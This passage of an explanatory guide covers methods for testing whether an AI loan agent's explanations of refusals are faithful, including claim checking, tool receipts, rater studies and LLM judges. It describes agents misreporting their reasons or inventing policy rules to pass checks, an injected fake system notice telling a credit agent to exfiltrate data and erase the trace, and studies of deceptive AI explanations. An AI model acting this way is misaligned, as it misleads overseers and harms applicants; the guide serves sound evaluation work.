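The non-empty rule rejects only the answer made of blank spaces, and it would accept that one too if the code left out "strip". The other four answers arguably satisfy the first principle of Phillips and colleagues, which sets no standard of quality. "Because of our analysis" is a placebic explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) quotes another, "This move is the most advantageous", from a study of advice to chess players.

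The additions make the result worse. The minimum length removes "Because of our analysis", but also the true account, which has only 11 words. The keyword rule removes the restatement of the decision and leaves only the answer about the wrong person. Adding "job" to the keywords would keep the true account in this case, but the tester would have to foresee every factor the agent might use, including those the lender never adopted.

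Required fields have a similar problem. Suppose the explanation must name a factor, its value and the policy rule it breaks. An agent that refused the applicant because of their time in the job can enter "time in job" and "eight months", but has no policy rule to cite. It fails the check if it leaves that field blank but passes if it invents a rule.

A program with no model behind it can satisfy the non-empty, length and keyword rules by returning the same string for every application:

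"The applicant's debt payments are too high for the applicant's income, and the credit file shows missed payments in the past year."

This is accurate for the applicant in the loan case. If the test also requires fields, the program can return "debt ratio", "above the limit" and "maximum debt ratio" each time. The tester can catch this program by submitting two very different applications and requiring different explanations. But a slightly longer program could divide each applicant's debt payments by income and insert the result into a fixed sentence. It would print "48%" for the loan case and the correct figure for every other applicant, regardless of what led to the recommendation.

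Length and keyword rules are more useful for warning of problems than for deciding whether an agent passes. A sudden rise in explanations under 15 words may mean that a prompt has changed or a tool has stopped returning data, so someone should read a sample. A single short explanation is not enough reason to fail the agent.

### What a pass adds

A pass should raise a tester's confidence that an explanation is faithful only to the extent that faithful explanations pass more often than unfaithful ones. Suppose 70% of the loan agent's explanations are faithful, and 99% of faithful explanations pass the presence check, compared with 98% of unfaithful ones. These rates and those below are invented.

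Out of 1,000 explanations, 700 are faithful and 693 of those pass. Of the 300 unfaithful ones, 294 pass. The share of passing explanations that are faithful is:

693 / (693 + 294) = 693 / 987 ≈ 70.2%

Before the test, the tester could be 70% confident that any given explanation was faithful. After a pass, the figure is 70.2%.

Now suppose a different check passes 90% of faithful explanations and 30% of unfaithful ones. This time 630 faithful and 90 unfaithful explanations pass:

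630 / (630 + 90) = 630 / 720 = 87.5%

The improvement has a cost, because this check also rejects 70 faithful explanations, ten times as many as the presence check.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that an explanation is faithful start at 700 to 300, or 7 to 3, and a pass multiplies them by the pass rate for faithful explanations divided by the pass rate for unfaithful ones. For the presence check, that ratio is 0.99 / 0.98, or about 1.01, so the odds barely change. For the stronger check, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, which gives odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%.

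It would take 109 independent passes on checks as weak as the presence check to provide as much evidence as one pass on the stronger check. Repeating the presence check on the same text adds no evidence.

The share of passing explanations that are faithful also depends on how many were faithful to begin with. If only 20% of all explanations were faithful, about 20.2% of those that passed the presence check would be faithful. For the stronger check, the figure would be about 43%, so most of the explanations that passed would still be unfaithful.

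The presence check is far more informative about whether the officer or applicant will receive any reasons. In the first example, 13 of the 1,000 explanations fail. If those failures are empty fields, a lender that copies the field into 10,000 refusal letters a month would send about 130 without reasons.

To replace the invented pass rates with real ones, a tester needs a set of explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. A presence check can't produce that set, because it doesn't compare the explanation with anything.

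## Checking the explanation against the agent's records

A tester can compare the loan agent's explanation with the application, the credit file, the lender's policy and the execution trace. Checking one claim at a time works best, because a single sentence can mix a correct figure with an invented one.

### Splitting and matching the claims

Suppose the agent now gives a longer explanation:

"The applicant's debt payments take up 48% of monthly income, above the policy limit of 40%. The credit file shows three missed payments in the past year. I also checked the employment record. The debt ratio was the main reason for my recommendation."

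The tester first splits the explanation into claims that could each be true or false on their own. The first sentence of the explanation contains two claims, since the agent could get the ratio right and the limit wrong. The tester then looks for the record that should settle each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

| Claim | Where to look | What the record shows | Mark |
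|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments take up 48% of income. | Application | 1,440 / 3,000 = 0.48 | Supported |
| The policy limit is 40%. | Lending policy | 40% | Supported |
| The applicant missed three payments. | Credit file | Two missed payments | Contradicted |
| The agent checked the employment record. | Execution trace | A call to the employment database, which returned a start date | Supported |
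| The debt ratio was the main reason. | Nowhere | Nothing that settles it | Unverifiable |

The share of grounded claims is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims:

3 / 5 = 60%

If the tester left the unverifiable claim out of the total, the share would be 3 / 4, or 75%, so readers need to know which claims the total includes to interpret the score. Reporting all three counts avoids this problem.

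An agent can also raise its share by adding correct but trivial facts. Five of them, such as the applicant's name and the application date, would raise the share to 8 / 10, or 80%, but the explanation would still include a missed payment that never happened. For a refusal, a sensible rule is to pass only explanations with no contradicted claims, whatever the share.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey, give a similar formula for agents that cite documents:

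A = |D_cite ∩ D_ret| / max(1, |D_cite|)

D_cite is the set of documents the agent cites, and D_ret is the set its tools retrieved. If the agent cites four documents and its tools retrieved three of them, the score is 0.75. An agent that cites nothing scores 0. Raza and colleagues offer this score as a simple check on faithfulness, but it catches only invented sources. The loan agent could cite the real credit file for the three missed payments and score 1.

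The tester should check the explanation against the records as they stood when the agent made its recommendation. If someone corrects the credit file the next day, a comparison with the live database could mark a claim as wrong even though the agent reported its source accurately.

Checking the same claim against the file and the trace can also produce different results. When the agent misreads the debt payments as $1,040 and reports a ratio of about 35%, that figure matches the trace but not the application. The tester should record both results, because together they show that the error came from how the agent read the application.

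Software can do much of the matching, but it needs testing too. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, had language models write reports for doctors on patients' risk of dementia. The reports had to describe a separate model's prediction, using a table of how much each type of medical data had contributed to it. Another language model split the reports into claims, and hand-written rules compared the claims with the table. The rules missed most errors of direction, in which a report presents a factor as raising the risk when the table shows that the factor lowered the risk.

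A loan checker that only searches the file for "eight months" would make the same mistake and accept the sentence "Eight months in the job counts in the applicant's favour." Testers can find such gaps by planting errors in correct explanations and counting how many the checker catches.

### Looking for what the explanation leaves out

An explanation can match the agent's records in every claim and still omit the most important fact. To look for omissions, the tester first lists the facts in the records that bear on the decision, then reads the explanation and ticks off the ones it mentions.

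For the loan, the list might contain the debt ratio, the policy limit, the missed payments and the eight months in the job. The explanation covers three of these four facts, omitting the eight months, and gets the number of missed payments wrong. The omission is conspicuous because the agent says it checked the employment record but doesn't say what it found.

An omission is worth checking but isn't always a fault. If the eight months had no effect on the recommendation, the agent was right to leave them out. Coverage is also easy to inflate, since a program that pasted the whole credit file into every explanation would score 100%.

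Testers should also check whether the agent's explanation acknowledges missing data. In Kamalov's study, some patients' records lacked a brain scan or another costly test. The software had filled the gaps with substitute values, so the table could still show a missing test contributing to the prediction. Three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) acknowledged the missing tests in 48% of cases when the prompt didn't name those tests, and in 88% when it did.

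Some reports contained the opposite error and described a test as missing when it had been done. This happened in 3.0% of the reports on complete records when the models wrote free prose, and in none when they filled in a template. A tester who gives the loan agent credit files with a missing page should therefore also include complete files and check that the agent doesn't report gaps in them.

### Explaining a whole run

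People who use a single prediction mostly want to know why the model gave that answer, but an agent's run raises more questions. Chaduvula and colleagues list several, including why the agent chose a tool, abandoned a strategy, carried an incorrect value forward or failed to recover from an error.

An auditor might ask why the loan agent looked up the employment record when the policy has no rule about time in a job. A developer might ask why it planned to consider a smaller loan and then didn't. Suppose the agent answers that a smaller loan wouldn't have helped, but the trace shows that it called the loan calculator, received an error message and never tried again. The answer may be true, but the agent had no result from the calculator to support it. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each intention an agent states to the action, tool output and change of state that followed, and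 reporting any mismatch between what the agent said and what it did.

Methods designed for single predictions, which usually score how much each input contributed to the output, don't find such mismatches. Chaduvula and colleagues found these scores fairly stable for a simple program that sorts job adverts. When they altered the inputs, the rankings of words by importance before and after the change had a correlation of 0.86.

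They then examined 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent. They reduced each run to a list of the behavioural rules it had broken, trained a small model to predict success from that list, and scored each rule's contribution. The scores showed which broken rules were associated with failure across all the runs, but someone had to read the trace to find where a particular run had gone wrong.

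Inconsistent state tracking was the clearest sign of failure. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The paper's abstract reports this 36-percentage-point difference as a relative drop of 49%. Runs with faulty tool calls succeeded more often than runs without them (70% against 57%), perhaps because those agents attempted more complex operations.

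These correlations come from only fifty runs, and a hard task may cause both the inconsistency and the failure. Even so, they are a good reason to check a figure in the loan agent's explanation against the application and at every step where the figure appears.

### Tool receipts and the agent's own statements

A tester who uses a trace as evidence needs to know which lines the model wrote and which came from the harness or a tool. If the model wrote "I have checked the employment record" in the trace, that line can't confirm the same claim in its explanation, because the model wrote both.

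*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), an open specification for recording evaluations of agents, turns this difference into a rule. Each piece of evidence has a type and a source, which together determine whether it can "witness" the agent's behaviour or only supply context. A tool's result counts as a witness only if the evaluator also cites the agent's call to that tool.

In one worked example, a credit-underwriting agent received a message containing a supposed system notice, which told it to send an export to an outside email address and then delete the address from its working notes. The agent replied that it had processed the export. Under the specification, the record of the tool call, known as a tool receipt, is the evidence of the action, and the reply only helps to locate it. The message is context, since it shows that the agent received the instruction but not that it obeyed.

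Evaluators can treat the agent's words as evidence if they tie the claim to an exact passage, which makes sense when the behaviour in question is something the agent said. An exact quotation can prove that the loan agent told the officer it had checked the employment record, but evaluators need a record of the check itself to prove that it happened.

The same example shows that language models can be unreliable at matching claims to evidence. A panel of them decided 184 of the 243 claims in the evaluation. In 43 of those decisions, the panel's only evidence was a quotation that the software couldn't find in any source for that turn of the conversation. This rate may not apply elsewhere, because Bousetouane works for the company that maintains the specification, and that company's test software produced the data. A tester who uses a language model for the matching can easily catch such errors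 by requiring an exact quotation for every match and searching the sources for it with ordinary code.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that issues a signed receipt for each tool call. Any later change to the tool's name, the time or the number of results makes the signature invalid. Comparing the agent's explanation with the receipts reveals calls it made up, which have no receipt, and calls it left out. Code written for each tool also extracts important facts from its output, such as counts, prices and dates. For the credit file, that code could extract "missed payments: 2", and the agent's claim of three would fail automatically.

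A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the receipt, but not that its contents support the agent's claim. For audits of agents that use tools, *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports the results of these two checks separately. It also warns that receipts can retain sensitive material. A lender that keeps full receipts stores a second copy of applicants' credit data, so it has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

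### Writing the explanation from the trace

Another approach is to build the explanation from the records. In the method of Vineis and colleagues, software first converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps, keeping what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned. When a language model then proposes evidence for a requirement, it must cite an exact item in the trace. Ordinary code discards proposals that cite a missing item or the wrong type of item, then labels how well the trace supports each step. Finally, the model writes a narrative from the labelled report alone.

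Some of the labels mark evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, if a tool has already returned the credit file with its two missed payments and the agent fetches the same file again, the label for that step is "missed external evidence". The narrative can then include the agent's failure to act on an answer it already had, which the agent might never have mentioned.

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from three agents. One agent alternated between reasoning and tool calls in a single loop. Another worked in rounds of planning, acting and reflecting. The third agent's traces came from TRAIL, a public collection that mostly records internal reasoning and doesn't show explicit calls to outside tools. All three agents attempted 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The first two also attempted 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts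 from several documents.

The researchers compared the full method with two simpler ones. In the first, a model filled in the whole structured report from a single prompt, and the full method's narrator turned that report into a narrative. In the second, a model read the raw trace and wrote the narrative directly. All three methods used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so differences in the results came from the procedure.

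Even with up to 20 attempts per trace, the direct method failed to produce a report for 99 of the 548 traces. The single prompt failed for 14, and the full method never failed. Some of the direct method's failures occurred because the trace was too long for the free service the researchers used, so a model that accepts longer inputs would probably fail less often.

The earlier figures of 82% for the full method and 6% for the single prompt are average scores against reference reports that people wrote by hand for 32 traces:

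NFI = (requirements correctly represented, over all steps) / (requirements in the reference, over all steps)

NFI stands for "normalized faithfulness of the intermediate representation". A requirement counted as an error if any part of its entry was wrong, including the pointer to the evidence, so the single prompt's 6% doesn't mean that 94% of the content in those reports was invented. The formula also doesn't penalize a report for adding invented requirements, because its denominator contains only what the annotator recorded.

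The full method scored 0.904 for the single-loop agent, 0.842 for the planning agent and 0.644 for TRAIL. The TRAIL score comes from only eight traces, but a lower score is expected when traces record so little tool use.

People also rated the narratives for faithfulness to the trace, completeness, language and overall quality. On the 26 traces with both narratives, they preferred the full method in 80 of 104 comparisons and the direct method in one, with 23 ties. The direct narratives were often misleading. People rated 73% of them reasonably complete, but gave 46% the lowest mark for faithfulness to the trace.

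More surprisingly, about 90% of the narratives written from the single-prompt reports were faithful to those reports, but raters found only 48% complete, compared with 94% for the full method, because the narrator had accurately described a poor summary. A loan tester who checks an explanation against a model-written summary can likewise miss what the summary left out, so the tester has to compare the explanation with the original log.

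The human evaluation covered only 12 distinct questions, and the reference reports used the same format as the method under test. An LLM judge that compared several hundred more pairs also favoured the full method overall, although it was more lenient on weak narratives than people were. The full method's advantage over direct writing seems real, but its size could differ for loan decisions or a stronger model.

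### The Minimal Explanation Packet

An auditor who examines a refusal a year later needs the explanation and its evidence together. Raza and colleagues propose a standard bundle for each decision, called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It has six parts, shown here with invented contents for the loan case.

| Part | Contents for the loan case |
|---|---|
| Plan summary | Fetch the file, look up the policy, calculate the ratio. Rejected alternative: a smaller loan. |
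| Evidence references | Identifiers and hashes for the application, the credit file and the policy |
| Tool traces | Calculator input 1,440 / 3,000, output 0.48, no error |
| Policy and fairness results | The application exceeded the 40% limit. Any measured disparity between groups of applicants. |
| Signatures and times | Signatures for the agent and the lender, with start and end times |
| Resource use | Energy, carbon emissions and number of computing steps, where the lender can measure them |

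A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone later changes the number of missed payments from two to three, the file's hash will no longer match the one in the packet.

Before the system releases a decision, software also uses the packet to check the signatures and hashes, how closely the plan agrees with the trace, and whether the disparity between groups stays within a limit. If any check fails, the software flags the decision, notifies a person and rolls the decision back. A lender would have to choose and justify the thresholds for agreement and disparity.

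Chaduvula and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the survey, use the same name for a simpler packet with three parts: the explanation, the evidence linked to it, and signals of its reliability, such as whether replaying the run gives consistent results. This version is easier to adopt, and the tester's table of supported and contradicted claims would fit among the reliability signals. Raza and colleagues leave testing in deployed systems and with users to future work, so their packet is best used as a checklist of what to keep.

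### When every claim is true

Suppose the agent corrects its explanation. It now gives the 48% ratio, the 40% limit, the two missed payments and the eight months in the job, without saying which mattered most. Every claim matches the record and the explanation covers everything on the tester's list, but the reader still can't tell which of these facts led to the refusal.

The trace could rule out the ratio as the reason if it showed that the agent recommended declining before receiving the debt figure from any source, but it can't confirm that the ratio was the reason.

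Two loan agents could fetch the same records, make the same calculation, recommend declining and cite the 48% ratio. The first would have approved the loan if the ratio had been below 40%, while the second declines anyone who has been in a job for less than a year. Only the first agent's explanation is faithful, but their traces are identical, so any check that uses only the trace must give both explanations the same mark, and both packets would pass the gate.

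Adding each agent's chain of thought to its trace wouldn't show which agent relied on the ratio, because the second agent could write about the ratio there too. Raza and colleagues advise treating an agent's reports about itself as hypotheses to test by intervention. In the loan case, the tester could lower the debt payments until the ratio is within the limit and see which agent still declines.

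## Asking people or other models to rate the explanation

Comparing an explanation with the agent's records doesn't show whether anyone can follow it. Suppose the loan agent explains its refusal as "DTI 0.48 > 0.40, rule 17". This matches the file, but most applicants would learn nothing from it. An accurate explanation fails its purpose if its readers can't understand it, so the tester also has to show explanations to readers and ask what they understood.

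### Setting up the study

The raters should resemble the people who will use the explanations. Loan officers can judge whether an explanation helps them check a recommendation, but they know the jargon too well to judge whether an applicant would understand the explanation. The agent's developers are poor raters for either purpose because they know enough about the agent to fill in whatever the explanation leaves out.

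Each rater sees an application, the recommendation and an explanation, then scores the explanation using a rubric that lists the criteria and describes what each score means. Here is a short rubric for the loan case, with scores from 1 to 4.

| Criterion | A score of 1 means | A score of 4 means |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | I can't tell what counted against the applicant. | I could repeat the reason in my own words after one reading. |
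| Usefulness | It gives the applicant nothing to check or change. | It names a fact the applicant can check and how far that fact would have to change. |
| Plausibility | This doesn't look like a reason to refuse a loan. | This looks like a good reason to refuse a loan under the policy. |

The sentence about the 48% would probably get 4 for clarity, 4 for plausibility and 3 for usefulness, since the applicant still has to work out that payments must fall by $240. It would get the same scores even if the agent had actually declined because of the eight months in the job. The rubric doesn't include faithfulness because raters can't see what led the agent to decline.

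A scale with an even number of points has no neutral middle, so raters have to lean one way. Vineis and colleagues used four-point scales for completeness, language and overall quality. They wrote down what the scores meant so that their human raters and their LLM judge would apply the same rules.

Single scores are hard to interpret because some raters are more generous than others. It helps to show each rater two explanations of the same case and ask which is better. Raters shouldn't know which agent wrote which explanation, and software should shuffle the order so that neither agent's version always comes first.

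The tester also needs to know how far the raters agree. Two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of explanations on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts. Suppose two officers each accept 90 out of 100 explanations and give the same verdict on 90. By chance, they would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1%, so pₑ is 0.82 and κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

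For scales with several points, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. A low kappa often means the rubric is vague. Raters can all be wrong even when kappa is high, because it only shows that they apply the rubric in the same way.

### When the form of a reason is enough

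A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but conveys no information. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a copier in a university library and asked to go first. The experimenters either gave no reason, said "because I have to make copies", which anyone at a copier could say, or said "because I'm in a rush". The request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

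| Request | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 people agreed | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For small requests, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large requests, it worked no better than giving no reason.

People who retell the study often leave out the large requests. The statistician Andrew Gelman complains about this in a blog post, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). When small and large requests are combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The 12.5-point gain from the empty reason has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily explain it. The 33-point gain for small requests is more than twice its standard error, but it comes from only 30 people, and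 Gelman notes that the researchers could have made many other comparisons.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the experiment with other wordings and did not reproduce the result. People complied less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was feeling really sick, so they were paying attention to the content. Gelman reports that Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

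This matters for the loan case because the explanation's readers have different amounts at stake. An applicant who has just been denied a loan has good reason to read it closely. An officer who has 60 files to clear and can accept each recommendation with one click is probably more like the person facing a small request.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave 30 people with a background in IT a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations, which described how the app used the mother's details to calculate calories and nutritional values,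 and how certain its recommendations were.

The participants then answered five questions about trust on a five-point scale. Without explanations, the median answer was 3 on four questions and 4 on one. With placebic explanations, it was 4 on all five, and with real explanations, it was 4 on four questions and 5 on one. The app also recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people did in each of the other two groups.

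Each group had ten people, so these results are only suggestive, and Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests on them. Even if placebic explanations had no effect, the four people who chose salad in those two groups would all be in the same group by chance about 9% of the time. The researchers also warn that their results may not apply to other kinds of recommendation, such as financial products.

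### Larger studies since

Researchers at the University of Tulsa have since run two larger studies, which only partly support the earlier results. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, an AI assistant taught chess tactics to three groups of people. One group received no explanations, one received placebic explanations, and one received informative explanations, such as that a pawn attacks the king and rook at once. Among the 96 people who completed the survey, the three groups were about equally satisfied. But in a test where they had to solve puzzles without help, the informative group scored higher than the placebic group. The placebic group had the highest average score during practice, but its average fell by 21% in the test.

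Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, repeated the comparison with three groups of 63 people, who had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security. A placebic explanation might be that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. An informative one added that the person had a long lifespan, so larger monthly payments would be worth waiting for. In the test, the informative group missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations.

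The survey didn't show this difference. The placebic and informative groups' satisfaction with the agent was equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale, although the evidence for this equivalence only just met the usual statistical standard. The survey itself may be part of the problem, since one of its three statements about satisfaction was "I enjoyed the AI agent."

People who did better on the test were also more satisfied with the practice session. They filled in the survey after seeing their results, so their answers may partly reflect how well they did. A loan officer who has just had a recommendation overturned might rate its explanation lower for the same reason.

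Neither of these studies found that a placebic explanation satisfied people more than no explanation, so that claim now looks weak. There is better evidence that satisfaction scores fail to separate empty explanations from informative ones, which is the bigger problem for a tester. However, each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and most were new to the task, so raters who use a rubric to compare two explanations of the same case may do better.

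Ratings of usefulness can also give a different result from a test of what people learned. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of agents that had learned by trial and reward. The results differed depending on whether they measured how well people could predict an agent's actions or how useful people found its explanations. Their agents weren't language models, but the same could easily happen with a loan agent. An officer may call the sentence about the 48% very useful and still not know what the agent will recommend for the next applicant.

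### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

The explanations in the Tulsa studies were empty or informative, but never false. An MIT study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), tested explanations that argue for a wrong answer. In it, 128 people judged 14 news headlines before and after reading a fact-checker's explanation, which was either honest or deceptive and was labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. According to its full title, the deceptive systems were just as convincing as the honest ones.

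The group's larger experiment, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict. Its 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After rating a statement, they saw an AI's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their rating. Half of the design used verdicts alone, and the other half added an explanation written by the language model GPT-3.

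A wrong verdict on a news headline, given without an explanation, raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because it wasn't in the preregistered analysis plan, and because a person who already leans towards the right answer has more room to move away from it than towards it. The researchers had also filtered GPT-3's output for good explanations, so the experiment shows the effect of well-chosen false explanations rather than average ones.

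Readers did notice some faults. Some deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that they wouldn't have supported the verdict even if they were true. Belief in a false headline was 0.35 points lower with an invalid deceptive explanation than with a valid one. The researchers found no significant difference for true headlines. A panel might therefore catch a loan explanation whose conclusion doesn't follow from its reasons, but the sentence about the 48% doesn't have that flaw.

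Choosing knowledgeable raters may help less than expected. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that ratings from experts in the task are more meaningful. But in the MIT experiment, people who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. These people rated their own knowledge, so a tester who wants expert raters would do better to check their expertise with a few questions about lending.

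### A rating with the wrong name

A tester can run a rating study well and still misdescribe what it measured. In *Agent4POI*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that recommends places to visit, such as a café for a birthday dinner, and asked 50 people to rate its explanations for faithfulness, coherence and help with decisions. The agent scored 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.47 and 3.12 for the two other systems tested.

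Raters judged faithfulness by whether the explanation matched the recommendation. Wang and colleagues chose this definition because ordinary users can apply it without examining the model's internals. It is a sensible question for users, but it measures whether the explanation fits the answer, which is part of plausibility. For example, "The applicant's debt payments exceed the limit" matches "decline" even if something else led the agent to decline.

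The agreement check doesn't help with this because it shows only that the annotators judged matching consistently. Two annotators independently rated half of the explanations and reached a kappa of 0.72, which is good.

A buyer who reads that an agent scored 4.31 for faithfulness could reasonably conclude that its explanations give its real reasons. Publishing the exact question next to the score would prevent this mistake. For the loan agent, "officers gave it 4.3 out of 5 for whether the reason fits the recommendation" is longer than "faithfulness: 4.3" but much harder to misread.

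### Using a language model as the judge

Human raters are slow and expensive. An LLM judge, a language model that scores explanations by a written rubric, can rate all of the loan agent's explanations overnight and do it again after each change to the agent. The judge needs the same material as a human rater, including the application and the policy.

The order in which LLM judges see two answers can affect which one they prefer. They also tend to favour longer answers and text they generated themselves. The tester can run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change, check whether the winning explanations are simply the longer ones, and use a judge from a different developer than the agent's.

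Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to run their agent and to judge its explanations. GPT-4o scored all three systems higher than people had on every criterion. The difference was 0.21 points on each criterion for their own agent, and between 0.04 and 0.16 for the other two systems. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but GPT-4o rated the whole test set and people rated only a sample, so the pattern could have another cause.

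Vineis and colleagues were more careful. They used one model to write accounts of agents' runs and a different one to judge them. The judge saw a structured report of each run instead of the raw trace. They didn't assume an LLM judge would be reliable on long, complex traces, so they had people compare the structured reports with the raw traces.

The researchers also planned to check the judge against people before relying on it at scale. The judge and the people rated the same sample. The researchers then reduced each score to positive or negative and calculated the percentage of ratings that agreed. They also calculated a weighted kappa on the full scale. This is a good procedure, but a tester also needs the judge's recall, the share of bad explanations it flags.

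This is because bad explanations are usually a minority. Suppose people rated 1,000 of the loan agent's explanations and found 50 bad ones. The table shows how three invented judges might do on the same set.

| Judge | Bad ones flagged, out of 50 | Good ones flagged, out of 950 | Agreement with people | Kappa | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| Lenient | 20 | 0 | 97% | 0.56 | 40% |
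| Strict | 40 | 60 | 93% | 0.50 | 80% |

The judge that passes every explanation agrees with people 95% of the time, but it is useless because it never catches a bad one. Measuring agreement with kappa reveals this problem. However, the lenient judge also gets a higher kappa than the strict one, even though it misses 30 bad explanations and the strict judge misses 10.

Which judge is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the lender sends flagged explanations to a person, the strict judge creates 100 reviews, 60 of them unnecessary. That is a few hours' work, but a bad explanation that the judge misses may lead an applicant to try to fix the wrong thing, so the strict judge is better for refusals.

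### Control items

To test whether raters can recognise a bad explanation, the tester can include some known bad ones. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones, as well as with no explanation, so that researchers can separate the effect of the content from the effect of merely giving a reason. A tester can include placebic explanations among those a panel rates for the same purpose.

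Two kinds of control are easy to make for the loan case. A placebic explanation might read, "We recommend declining this application because our assessment of the information provided did not support approval." A swapped explanation is a real one from another applicant's file, such as one that cites a debt ratio of 55%. It should come from another refusal, or raters will notice that it doesn't match the recommendation. Raters can then recognise it only if they have the application and compare the two, so a swapped explanation tests whether they do.

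Suppose a panel of loan officers rates 60 explanations without knowing that 20 of them are controls. An explanation counts as accepted if its median usefulness score is 3 or 4. The table gives invented results for this panel and a second one.

| Explanations | Number shown | First panel accepts | Second panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Placebic | 10 | 8 | 2 |
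| Swapped | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Both panels accept 90% of the agent's explanations, so a test without controls would give the same result for each. But the first panel also accepts 17 of the 20 controls (85%), so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an explanation is the agent's own rather than a control by 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. The second panel accepts 15% of the controls, so its acceptance multiplies those odds by 6.

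The tester shouldn't use the first panel's scores as evidence that the agent's explanations are good. The officers accepted nine out of ten swapped explanations, which suggests they weren't comparing the explanation with the file. The tester could require each rater to mark the figure in the application that supports the explanation before scoring it, then repeat the study with new controls. The tester should set the standard in advance, for example that a panel must reject at least eight of the ten controls of each kind.

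Whether to warn raters that some explanations are defective depends on the purpose of the test. Officers who know this will read more carefully than usual, which helps the tester find as many faults as possible but gives a misleading picture of what officers would miss at work. If the tester doesn't warn them, they should learn about the controls afterwards, as the participants in the larger MIT experiment did.

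The tester should check an LLM judge with the same controls, and can use many more of them than with human raters. A judge that flags 8 out of 10 bad explanations could have a true recall from about 44% to 97%. If it flags 40 out of 50, the range narrows to about 66% to 90%. The tester should report recall separately for each kind of control, because a judge may catch every wrong debt ratio and still accept an explanation like "because our assessment did not support approval".

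## How far a model can report its own reasons

Raters and record checks both examine the loan agent from the outside. The agent can also give its own reasons, but it produces them in the same way it produces "decline", and nothing in that process forces them to describe what led to the recommendation.

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Lenders often refuse loans because the applicant has too much debt, so once the text contains "decline" and the officer's question, a sentence about the 48% ratio is a likely continuation whether or not the ratio affected the recommendation.

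As a model writes an explanation, it can draw on internal values it calculated for earlier parts of the conversation, and these may carry some information about what drove its decision. But developers mostly train models to write text that is likely and that people rate highly, and a model can produce such text without using that information.

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the models explained their answers by selecting parts of the input, their selections largely agreed with human judgement but didn't fully match the models' decision process. The paper describes such an explanation as the model's "guess", based on its training data. For the loan agent, a good guess would be the debt ratio.

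### Three reasons for doubt

Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to question whether self-explanations are faithful. One is that a model has no access to the internal processes that generate its output. That claim is too strong if it means that nothing from the earlier computation can reach the explanation. But the model has no separate record of its decision to look up, whereas a developer can look up a tool call in a trace.

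Another reason is that asking for an explanation can change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that such requests affect the accuracy of models' predictions. This matters less for the loan agent, which recommends first and explains afterwards. But if its instructions require it to give reasons, it may favour the recommendation that is easier to defend.

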